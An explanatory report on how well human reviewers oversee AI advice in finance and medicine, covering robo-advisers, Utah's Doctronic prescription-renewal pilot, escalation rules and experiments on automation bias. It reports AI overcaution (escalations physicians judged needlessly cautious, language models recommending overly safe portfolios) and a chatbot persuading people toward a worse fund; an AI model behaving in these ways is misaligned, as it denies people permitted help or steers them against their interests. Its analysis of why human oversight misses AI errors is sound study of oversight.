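A client might mistakenly enter a retirement age of 55 instead of 65, leading the algorithm to recommend too few shares. An adviser who asks about the client's job on the first call, spots the mistake and has the software redo the plan would be exercising real oversight, but this study would almost certainly have missed it.

Greig and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group of clients without an adviser, so they could only compare advisers with one another. If all advisers catch such mistakes equally often, this comparison cannot show the effect of catching them. Even if some advisers are much better at it, their clients' returns might not show it, because some corrections increase a client's holding of shares and others reduce it. They did not measure errors caught at sign-up. The meeting logs record the purpose of each meeting, but the published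 results cover only who arranged it, how long it lasted and whether it was a regular check-in.

The 2023 draft has no group of clients without a human adviser, so it treats clients of low-retention advisers as closer to that condition. But those clients had the same sign-up call as everyone else and still spent nearly two hours a year with an adviser.

Vanguard had left the portfolios to the algorithm, so the advisers were not at fault for leaving them alone. Still, the result makes it unlikely that many advisers replaced the algorithm's choices with their own. Any checking they did was probably of the facts that went into the plan, or was too rare to affect the averages. Reviewing the plans properly would have taken more of their time and cost more money.

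The records also end in 2018, when clients who wanted to talk something over needed a person. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had participants choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. An AI chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Human advisers paid to persuade participants were significantly less effective. The chatbot was just as persuasive when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in the outcome.

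Choosing between two funds in an experiment is very different from living through months of a falling market, but the result makes it doubtful that only humans can persuade clients. Clients may still prefer a person. Advisorpedia's *Getting Financial Advice in the Age of AI* reports a survey in which 52% of Americans preferred to talk to a human for financial advice and 10% would choose an AI tool alone.

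### Talking a client out of selling

Reassurance may still be the most valuable thing an adviser provides. If a $500,000 portfolio falls by 20% and later recovers, a client who sells at the bottom and stays in cash loses $100,000. An adviser would struggle to add that much by correcting a well-diversified portfolio of cheap index funds. If a few phone calls keep the client invested, the avoided loss covers many years of fees.

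Vanguard's records fit this argument, since clients with high-retention advisers were no more likely to quit the service after a loss than at other times. But many clients who quit kept their accounts and may have kept the same funds, and Greig and colleagues do not report how many sold. They also count any month with a negative return as a loss. The period from 2014 to early 2018 included no crash like that of 2008, so the records do not show how well these advisers would have calmed clients in a panic.

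Clients say they feel better with an adviser. For *Quantifying the investor's view on the value of human and robo-advice*, Costa and Henshaw (2022) surveyed 1,518 American investors on behalf of Vanguard, through a third party that did not name the company. Of those with a human adviser, 80% reported peace of mind, and only 24% thought they would have it if they managed their investments alone. Among users of digital advice, the figures were 71% and 59%. The respondents had to imagine investing alone, and people who dread it are presumably more likely to hire a human. Still, 88% of the 135 people who used only a digital service said they would be willing to work with a human in future.

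Clients in the survey attributed 40% of a human adviser's value to portfolio management, 35% to financial planning and 25% to emotional benefits such as trust and peace of mind. Those with human advisers believed on average that the adviser had raised their returns from 10% to 15% a year, an improvement that Costa and Henshaw could not verify.

These respondents had human advisers of all kinds, many of whom presumably chose investments. At Vanguard's hybrid service, the algorithm chose the investments. If the service's clients think the same way as these respondents, they may be crediting the adviser with the software's results, and some may assume that the adviser has checked the portfolio.

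### When the client must approve each change

A French robo-adviser for workplace savings plans makes no changes without the client's agreement. It proposes a portfolio, and if the client's investments later drift too far from the target, it emails the client to suggest rebalancing, which means moving money between funds to restore the intended mix.

Bianchi and Brière (2024), in *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, followed more than 14,000 subscribers, using records from Amundi, the asset manager where Marie Brière works. They compared the subscribers with "robo-curious" savers, who had started to sign up and then declined. Subscribers logged in more often than before, even after the month they joined. Their returns rose by about 2.6 percentage points a year relative to the robo-curious group, partly because they took more risk and rebalanced differently. Subscribers may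 differ from people who decline in ways the comparison misses, though other comparison groups gave similar results.

Subscribers rebalanced after about 44% of the alerts. When they rebalanced, they followed the software's recommendation about 85% of the time. They acted on 22.5% of alerts in falling markets, compared with 48% in other periods.

The approval rule therefore blocked or delayed most of the changes that the software recommended, especially when markets were frightening. Nothing indicates that the advice was worse in those months. In the Toulouse School of Economics interview *Do robots make us better investors?* (2025), Milo Bianchi says that disciplined rebalancing matters most when markets are falling. Changes did not go ahead if clients failed to respond, and most of these clients probably did so because they were anxious or busy, not because they had judged the advice to be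 bad.

Keeping clients in control cost them very little on average. Bianchi and Brière estimate in their detailed results that automatic rebalancing would have earned 0.054% a year more, although their introduction gives 0.025%. The higher figure fits better with the total returns from September 2017 to June 2021, which were 12.61% for subscribers and would have been 12.85% with automatic rebalancing. But the effect varied widely between clients. The worst-affected 5% lost at least 2.9 percentage points a year by not following the software at once, while the 5% who benefited most, through luck or skill, gained at least 1.3 points.

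The low cost is a good argument for letting clients decide, but it is weak evidence that they can spot bad advice. Bianchi and Brière did not test any recommendations they knew to be wrong. A client who follows 85% of the software's suggestions when they are sensible might follow nearly as many if they were not. The drop in falling markets also suggests a use for a human adviser, who could phone clients who have ignored an alert. The French study had no such advisers, so it can't show whether a call would help.

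### When the adviser has the last word

Vanguard's advisers explained portfolios they had not chosen, but bankers in an experiment at a large German savings bank had much more control over the advice. The bank was considering offering its customers investments in personal loans. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) trained an AI model to predict which borrowers would default, then asked 27 experienced bankers to judge ten loans each. The bankers first decided without help whether to recommend investing. They then saw the AI's risk rating and made a final recommendation, with a cash reward for being right.

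The bankers' final recommendations matched the AI's in 70% of cases. They were three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be chance. Since the only options were to invest or not, a banker who disagreed with the AI either corrected a mistake or made one. Accuracy did not improve, so the bankers must have overruled correct advice about as often as incorrect advice.

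The same thing happened with the ten loans that the researchers later showed to customers. For each loan, the researchers used the bankers' most common recommendation, which differed from the AI's on two loans. The AI and the bankers were each right about seven of the ten, so the bankers had fixed one error and introduced a new one.

The bankers saw the AI's risk rating but not its recommendation, so the study did not quite test how they override the software. They also had no client to question and couldn't learn facts that the AI lacked. An adviser in a real meeting might do better.

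An adviser might also do worse. Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) found that human advisers strongly tend to recommend portfolios resembling their own, although older and more experienced advisers do this less. But software can have faults that a good adviser would correct. King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* describes a study in which 190 professional advisers and nine language models assessed the same fictional clients. Most of the models recommended safer portfolios than the professionals did, at a cost of up to £42,000 per £100,000 invested over 20 years. The advisers' fees would have offset much of that difference.

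The bankers affected whether customers followed the advice much more than they affected the advice itself. Yang and colleagues gave 130 of the bank's customers money to invest in the ten loans. Some received advice from the AI alone, and others from a banker working with the AI. Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice if a banker had been involved. On the four loans where the two sets of advice were identical, customers followed it in 79.2% of decisions when it came from a banker and the AI, and in 68.3% when it came from the AI alone. The effect was strongest for risky loans. A third group received the bankers' advice without learning that AI was involved, and followed it about as often as those who knew.

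Expecting better advice apparently was not why the customers followed the bankers. In an online follow-up experiment, Yang and colleagues gave everyone identical advice and said it was right about 70% of the time. Participants still followed it more when a banker was involved, by about seven points, even though they had expected a banker working alone to be right less than 70% of the time. Their beliefs about accuracy did not explain the effect, but it was linked to emotional trust in the adviser, particularly among people unsure of their own decisions.

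The bank's customers profited from this trust. Those who heard that a banker was involved had payoffs about 45% higher than those who received the AI's advice alone. But seven of the ten recommendations were right, and Yang and colleagues warn that if the software is unreliable, the same trust could lead customers to follow bad advice they would otherwise have discounted.

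## How often does a case reach a human, and what happens then?

The German bankers judged every loan themselves. Many services don't have enough expert time for that, so they send only some cases to a person.

Cases reach a person by three main routes. A fixed rule may send them, such as one requiring a physician to see any request for a blood thinner. The software may refer a case because its confidence in its answer is low. Or the client may ask for a person. EU law now gives this right to people buying financial services online. Each route misses some problems. A rule covers only the dangers its writers foresaw, and an error such as the miscalculated deadline in the plumber's claim can escape both the software and the client.

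### The deferral rule

Machine-learning researchers call the second route deferral and treat it as a comparison of costs:

**pass the case on if the software's expected loss > the person's expected loss + the cost of asking**

Software can decide whether to pass a case to a person by comparing expected losses, where an expected loss is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm it would do. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) studied an early version of this method, in which a machine declines to classify a pattern it is too likely to get wrong. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) also took account of how well the person would do, so the software can keep a hard case if the person would do even worse with it.

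Suppose that a wrongly renewed prescription does $1,000 of harm on average, and that a physician catches 40% of the software's errors and adds none. If the software has a 4% chance of being wrong about a patient, its expected loss is $40. Physician review reduces that loss to $24. If the physician's time costs $15, the total expected cost of escalating the case is $39, so the rule narrowly favours escalation. If the time costs $40, the total is $64 and the software should decide alone.

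The threshold works the same way across many patients. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 requests, the software has a 1% chance of error in 700, a 4% chance in 200 and a 20% chance in 100, for an expected total of 35 errors.

| Cost of asking | Escalate if the chance of error is above | Requests escalated | Errors among them | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 3.75% | 300 | 28 | about 11 |
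| $40 | 10% | 100 | 20 | 8 |

The escalation rate is 30% in the first row and 10% in the second, but the physician is equally careful in both. A firm that advertises a higher escalation rate may only have changed its threshold for escalation. If reading three times as many requests made the physician hasty, and the detection rate fell from 40% to below about 29%, the service would catch fewer than the eight errors it caught before.

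The firm has to estimate all these quantities. Software whose error estimates are too low will keep cases it should pass on, and a firm that overrates its reviewers will escalate cases for little benefit. The firm also has to decide whose losses to count. It pays for the physician's time, while the patient suffers most of the harm from a bad renewal. If the firm counts only its own losses, it will set a higher threshold for escalation than the patient would want.

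### Renewing a prescription in Utah

Utah has documented one escalation system in unusual detail. Doctronic, a company, has run a chatbot there since January 2026 that handles requests to renew prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular rules so that companies can test AI products, and its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for this test. The chatbot may renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

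The patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or its label, and pays a fee ($4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026)). The software looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a database of prescriptions that pharmacies have filled. It then asks the patient whether the drug is working, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. Finally, it recommends a renewal or escalates the request.

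The contract provides for all three routes to a person. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, a rule sends the case to a physician licensed in Utah. The software must also escalate cases that are complex or contain conflicting information, and patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists provide a fourth route. They can see that an AI generated the renewal and can refer it back to one of Doctronic's physicians.

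Some patients never reach a clinician. If the software can't identify the patient or make out the prescription, it tells them it can't help and gives them an email address for technical support.

### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published a data sheet on the first five months of Doctronic's pilot. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* both report its main figures. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI escalated the other 28%, and physicians considered 31% of these escalations overly cautious.

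Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72, and the physician questioned six or seven of these. The AI escalated the other 28, and the physician thought about nine of them could have been renewed. The two differed on about 15 requests, and the AI was more often the more cautious.

During this first phase, a physician had to approve every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. The 28% matters more for later phases, when only escalated requests will reach a physician in time to stop a renewal.

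When physicians questioned a recommendation, they asked for more information, such as a laboratory result. They may have asked out of caution or because they were used to seeing a fuller record, so the request doesn't prove the renewal was wrong.

### How 91% became 97%

The data sheet also contains a more flattering figure. In 97% of the cases where the AI recommended renewal, at least one of two physicians found the renewal appropriate. But a second physician looked only at the cases that the first had questioned. The calculation was therefore

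**91% + (9% × the share of questioned cases that the second physician approved) = 97%**

The second physician must have approved about two-thirds of the questioned cases. This procedure could raise the original 91% but not lower it, because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first physician had approved. Even approving half of the questioned cases at random would have raised the figure to 95.5%.

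Suppose instead that a second physician had reviewed every recommendation and, like the first, questioned 9 in 100. Three of those nine would have been cases the first physician also questioned, and the other six would have been cases the first had approved. At least one physician would have approved 97 of the 100 renewals, but both would have approved only 85. The 97% is accurate as the share of renewals that at least one physician approved, but it is a poor measure of how often the AI was right.

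The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for its medical board, concludes more modestly that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. This could well be true. In the hypothetical example, the physicians agree with each other in 88 cases out of 100, and each agrees with the AI in 91. To measure this properly, the state would need two physicians to judge the same cases, including those the first had approved, without knowing each other's answers.

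All the reviewers worked for Doctronic, which has an interest in the result. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. Under the contract, the first phase covers 250 patients, which suggests a sample of a few hundred requests at most. However, the state may have extended the phase, and some patients renewed several drugs.

Doctronic had earlier claimed much closer agreement. Fortune (2026) reports the company's statement that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. That figure is for treatment plans and comes from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations by the company's own scientists. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. The study did not test renewals. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, who thinks Utah should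 have demanded data on refills before the launch.

### What neither of them could see

Physicians used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. They could notice a bad inference from a patient's answers, but would have had more trouble noticing that a patient had left something out.

Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that a full health record may also show a new diagnosis of kidney disease, a recent pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. If a patient doesn't mention new kidney disease, nothing prompts the AI to escalate, and the reviewing physician has little reason to object. The case would then appear in the data sheet as agreement.

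The Office considered requiring patients to either allow access to the record or have a free telehealth appointment. It decided instead that Doctronic should recommend one or the other and note why any patients decline. The memo cites an estimate that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and the Office worried that a strict rule would exclude the people who stood to gain most.

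The memo's best argument is that patients lose less if Doctronic replaces a cursory review than if it replaces a thorough check-up. In ordinary clinics, a covering clinician often works through a queue of refill requests with little review of each patient's recent tests, and Utah's pharmacists can already provide an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. Delaying a renewal also carries a risk, and the memo cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year in connection with not taking their medicines as prescribed.

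But the Office concedes that the comparison has limits. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Missing information also tends to matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats.

The memo is less convincing when it argues that the drug list already deals with the problem. It says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but later proposes that patients taking the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban should have current laboratory results on file before a renewal, and that those taking the diuretic chlorthalidone should have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. If these drugs need such tests, the original list did not exclude every drug it was supposed to.

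The proposed changes show how a regulator can improve escalation without changing the software's confidence threshold. Before renewing a blood thinner, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, recent or planned procedures, and newly started drugs that interact with it. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The Office also wanted to remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. These rules would stop the AI from renewing some patients' prescriptions even when its confidence was high, because they don't depend on its estimate of its own errors.

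### Tuning the system

Adam Oskowitz, a physician and Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after seeing which escalations were overly cautious. If it could remove only those escalations, the escalation rate would fall from 28% to about 19%, and physicians would still see every escalated case they thought they needed to see.

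Raising the threshold would prevent some necessary escalations along with some unnecessary ones, and the company would have to check how many of each. A better approach would be to train the software to distinguish them, which may be what Oskowitz has in mind. Either method could reduce escalations by the same amount, so you couldn't tell from a lower rate which one the company had used.

The state seems to be in less of a hurry to reduce overcaution. TechTarget reports that, in its data sheet, the state calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and adds that reducing it would eventually improve access to care.

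### When the physician stops approving renewals

The phases of the pilot determine when physicians lose the power to stop a renewal. Published accounts disagree about them:

| Account | Before renewals go out | Next stage | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, signed October 2025 | Physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals | Physicians review every decision for the next 1,000 patients afterwards | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month |
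| Becker's Hospital Review, January 2026 | Physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug | The AI handles that class alone | |
| State's letter, April 2026 | Physicians approve every renewal until the AI is consistently safe | Physicians review renewals soon after issue | Physicians review a random sample |
| Fierce Healthcare, 2026 | Physicians review every case | The company samples 10% of cases | The company samples at random |

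The version in *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) would require many more advance checks than the contract does, because the drugs fall into several classes. Under Fierce Healthcare's version, physicians would check far fewer decisions in the second stage, about 100 instead of 1,000 if 1,000 patients each made one request. Some of these differences may reflect changes to the contract, which the state can amend in writing.

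According to all the accounts, physicians will eventually stop reviewing most renewals in advance. If the early rates held, 10,000 requests would produce 7,200 renewals recommended by the AI. In the first phase, a physician would have questioned about 650 of them, and two physicians would have questioned about 215. Later, all 7,200 would go straight to the pharmacy. A monthly audit of 5% to 10% would include between 32 and 65 of the 650, probably after the patients had collected their drugs.

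A prescription can still carry a physician's name when the physician no longer reads it. Under the contract, the state's licensing division agrees not to discipline a Doctronic provider who was only the "named prescriber" and relied on the AI without dealing directly with the patient. The patient can still sue, but the agreement lowers the provider's risk in signing prescriptions without reading them.

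### The doctors' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot immediately. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The members argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary, and look for side effects and interactions. Patients who keep renewing without this review could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

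The state refused the next day, mainly because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) also cited the limited drug list and the escalation rules. It said that several medical professionals had examined the pilot before launch and that the company had adopted many of their suggestions.

That is a reasonable response to the demand for immediate suspension, provided the physicians do more than sign. It doesn't address the objection to the later phases, when most patients would get renewals without this review. The state did invite the board to examine the agreement and escalation rates as they came in, and the Office's director later told Fierce Healthcare that the Office and the board had set up a joint working group.

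In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, addressed the later phases, arguing that agreement rates alone do not establish that the AI is safe to use independently. It said an evaluation should also look for important problems that the AI missed, medication errors, and wrongly approved or denied refills. It also warned that automation bias could raise the agreement rate. The College urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until an independent party has validated them.

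The pilot began without such a plan. In March, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, a Stanford summary of a *JAMA Health Forum* commentary (2026), noted that nobody planned to evaluate the pilot independently after launch or to publish Doctronic's own evaluation. The state has since improved on this by publishing the data sheet and starting an independent review. To answer the College, though, the reviewers would need to examine renewals that both the AI and Doctronic's physicians approved, using each patient's full record.

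The early safety evidence is encouraging but limited. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers found weaknesses that a user could exploit deliberately, but the Office thought the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The Office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

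Physicians were still reviewing every refill in Doctronic's Utah pilot in early July, when ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The 12-month contract was signed in late October 2025, so it would have expired in October 2026 unless the state granted the one extension it allows. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026), published on 9 October, covered Doctronic's pilot and three others.

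### Nolla's first hundred patients

Another of the four goes further by having its AI write new prescriptions. Nolla Health's system treats acne and can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

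Nolla therefore stops needing advance approval after 100 patients, compared with 250 for Doctronic. This makes some sense, since a poor choice of acne cream will usually do less harm than a mistaken renewal of a blood thinner. But 100 patients are too few to rule out fairly rare errors.

A rule of thumb in statistics gives the limits. If reviewers find no serious errors in *n* cases, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. After 100 clean cases that is 3%, and after 250 it is 1.2%. Both figures assume that reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only 40%, the limits become

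**3 ÷ (0.4 × 100) = 7.5%** for 100 patients, and **3 ÷ (0.4 × 250) = 3%** for 250.

So a clean first phase is weak evidence until somebody has also measured the physicians' detection rate. The later reviews of 400 and 1,000 patients would narrow the range.

Utah may soon have to set many more stages like these. In its slides, the state asked the medical board for help with about 40 new pilot proposals.

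### Banks, clinics, law and tax

Companies in other sectors also publish figures that look like escalation rates, but they count different things.

Bank of America reported in 2024 that more than 98% of clients got the answers they needed from Erica, its virtual assistant. That figure doesn't measure how many cases went to a person, because a client can get an answer and phone the bank anyway, or fail to get one and give up. It also doesn't measure how many of the answers were correct.

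Klarna, a Swedish payments company with a banking licence, counted conversations instead. It reported in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. It also reported a 25% drop in repeat enquiries, which is some evidence that the assistant was solving problems and not just ending chats. Both companies were describing their own products, and much of the work was customer service, such as answering questions about refunds. A bank's assistant could resolve nearly all such questions alone and still need a person for most questions about pensions.

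| Service | Published figure | Publisher | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic renewals | 28% escalated | State of Utah, using reviews by Doctronic's physicians | Requests that the AI passed to a physician instead of recommending renewal |
| Cedars-Sinai virtual clinic | All visits, by design | Cedars-Sinai | Patients who see a physician after the AI interview |
| Bank of America's Erica | Over 98% got answers | Bank of America | Clients who got the answer they needed |
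| Klarna's assistant | About two-thirds handled by AI | Klarna | Customer service chats |
| H&R Block's tax review | All returns submitted for it, by design | H&R Block | Returns that a professional checks |

Even the two medical services are hard to compare. Cedars-Sinai sends every case to a human, however uncertain the AI is. Doctronic's 28% comes from a narrow set of prescription renewals. The company also runs a free health chatbot, which had handled more than 14 million chats by the time of the Utah proposal. Users can pay $39 to see a physician by video, but the proposal does not include the share who do. Users who never book a visit get medical information without any human involvement, whether or not they need a doctor.

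H&R Block's 100% applies only to clients who choose the professional review. No public figure seems to exist for how often the company's AI assistant hands a tax question to a person, or how often Garfield's software refers a debt claim to the firm's founder.

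## Do human reviewers catch wrong advice?

Utah's agreement figures can't show how many errors its physicians missed, because nobody had established which renewals were wrong. Experimenters avoid this problem because they know which advice is wrong before they give it to reviewers. In most of these experiments, reviewers caught fewer than half of the errors, and some also rejected correct advice.

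### Four bad drafts out of eighteen

Some American health systems use AI to draft replies to messages patients send through an online portal. A doctor reads each draft, edits it if necessary and sends it.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025). Twenty primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each handled 18 messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The researchers checked whether each error remained in the reply the physician sent.

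On average, the 20 physicians corrected about a third of the flawed drafts, though they may have detected slightly more if some noticed an error but left it in. Each of the four flawed drafts got past at least 13 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. In a survey, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

Doctors in real clinics seem less willing to use the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so the figure may be low partly because some messages needed no reply. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of more than 10,000 replies in which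 physicians tended to keep the drafts' pleasantries and rewrite the substance.

These doctors probably discarded many bad drafts. But the discard rate has the same weakness as other override rates, because nobody counted the errors in the replies that went out.

### Twenty minutes of research

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people who had more time to check. The study is part of research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

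In their first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first answered alone, then consulted a chatbot and gave a final answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the chatbot, when asked directly, was wrong about exactly one of each person's four.

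Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after using the chatbot, which was right 75% of the time by itself. On the 192 questions the chatbot got wrong, participants answered correctly 72 times, or 37.5%, which is below the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

Participants caught about 21% of the chatbot's errors by questioning it. In these 40 cases, they drew out a contradiction or worked out the right answer by asking in several ways. The 37.5% figure overstates how well they checked because it includes 32 other cases, for a total of 72. In 20 of those 32, the chatbot gave the right answer during the conversation. The other 12 involved slips, outside help, prior knowledge or conversations that produced nothing useful.

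The participants also rejected correct answers. They got about 545 of the 768 questions right (71%), including 72 that the chatbot had got wrong. The other 473 or so were among the 576 questions the chatbot had got right, so the participants got about 100 of those wrong. These errors outnumbered the 72 corrections and left the participants' accuracy four points below the chatbot's.

Reviewers did better in the second study. It used 106 British freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, whose answers were again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to check, written by the same AI. Some could earn a $15 bonus for each right answer.

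Freelancers who saw only the AI's answer were right 74% of the time, and those who also had the checklist were right 73% of the time. Ten other people who did the research without AI help were also right 73% of the time. After their research, the freelancers were more confident in the AI's answers than before, even when those answers were wrong.

Two of the ten people without AI scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, although two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to establish much, but some people may have done worse with the AI's answer than they would have alone.

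Recchia and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that their participants knew little about, so the participants were more like clients checking advice they have received than professional reviewers. The plumber who approves a letter from Garfield is in a similar position, and probably has less than 20 minutes to check it.

### What expertise and training add

Professionals do not always do better. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale while seeing ratings they believed came from a new AI product. These ratings were correct for the first ten mammograms, to establish trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

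Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. They were more than twice as likely as inexperienced radiologists to give the correct rating despite a wrong suggestion, but they still rated most of those mammograms incorrectly.

A more recent trial tested whether AI training protects physicians from wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.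 Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Physicians who received only sound recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the others. The second figure averages three sound cases and three flawed ones. If the two groups did equally well on sound cases, the physicians were right in about 62% of the flawed cases:

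**(2 × 76.1%) − 90.5% = 61.7%**

The physicians in the Pakistani trial did much better than Biro's, although some may have avoided an error by not reading the recommendation. They were also diagnosing each case themselves, whereas Biro's physicians were editing a finished text. Both groups in the Pakistani trial had access to AI, so it does not show whether flawed AI is worse than none.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that used their accuracy without AI as a baseline. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were without AI.

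The nearest equivalent in finance is the German savings bank experiment, in which the bankers' most common recommendation corrected only one of the AI's three errors.

| Reviewers | How much of the advice was wrong | Result when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20 primary care physicians | 4 of 18 drafts | Fixed about 33% |
| 192 people recruited online | 1 of 4 answers | Reached the right answer in 37.5% |
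| 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 ratings | Right in 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
| 22 AI-trained physicians | 3 of 6 recommendations | Right in about 62% (estimated) |
| 27 bankers, taken together | 3 of 10 loans | Right about 1 of 3 |

The results are not strictly comparable. Finding the right answer is harder than noticing a wrong one, so a reviewer could spot an error and still fail to correct it. The AI models in the Recchia and Pakistan studies are also much less capable than current ones. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

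### Why people miss errors

Someone who sees the answer first tends to look for evidence that it is right. The freelancers knew the AI was usually correct, and they seem to have become more confident in its conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims.

This is a mistake because wrong answers usually contain plenty of true statements. Suppose that a reviewer is 75% confident in an answer and then finds a source that supports one of its claims. Suppose also that such a source exists for 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. The reviewer's confidence should rise only slightly:

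**(0.75 × 0.95) ÷ (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.80) = 78%**

If the reviewer assumes that only 20% of wrong answers would have a supporting source, the same calculation gives 93%.

For example, one Lojban question asked which of two sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The AI's checklist suggested looking up the phrase that the AI had translated as "At the funeral, I". That phrase appeared in both sentences, so confirming its meaning could not help anyone choose between them, though it might have made the AI's explanation look more reliable.

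Errors are also easier to overlook when they are rare. Imagine a reviewer who feels suspicious about 60% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, the chance that a suspicion is justified is

**(*e* × 0.6) ÷ (*e* × 0.6 + (1 − *e*) × 0.1)**

When a quarter of recommendations are wrong, 67% of the reviewer's suspicions are justified, but when 1% are wrong, only about 6% are, and a busy reviewer could reasonably learn to ignore most of them. The detection rate will therefore probably fall when errors are rare, even though the reviewer is just as able to tell right advice from wrong. None of the experiments in the table varied the error rate to test this. Between 22% and 50% of their advice was wrong, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors in a service whose software is nearly always right.

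Time pressure makes careful checking impractical. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every one and found this frustrating and ineffective. In the study of the Cedars-Sinai virtual clinic, the physicians who graded the recommendations took about 20 minutes per case, while the average visit lasted 17.7 minutes. A treating physician who checked the AI as thoroughly would spend longer on checking than on the average visit. But extra time alone doesn't solve the problem, as the freelancers showed.

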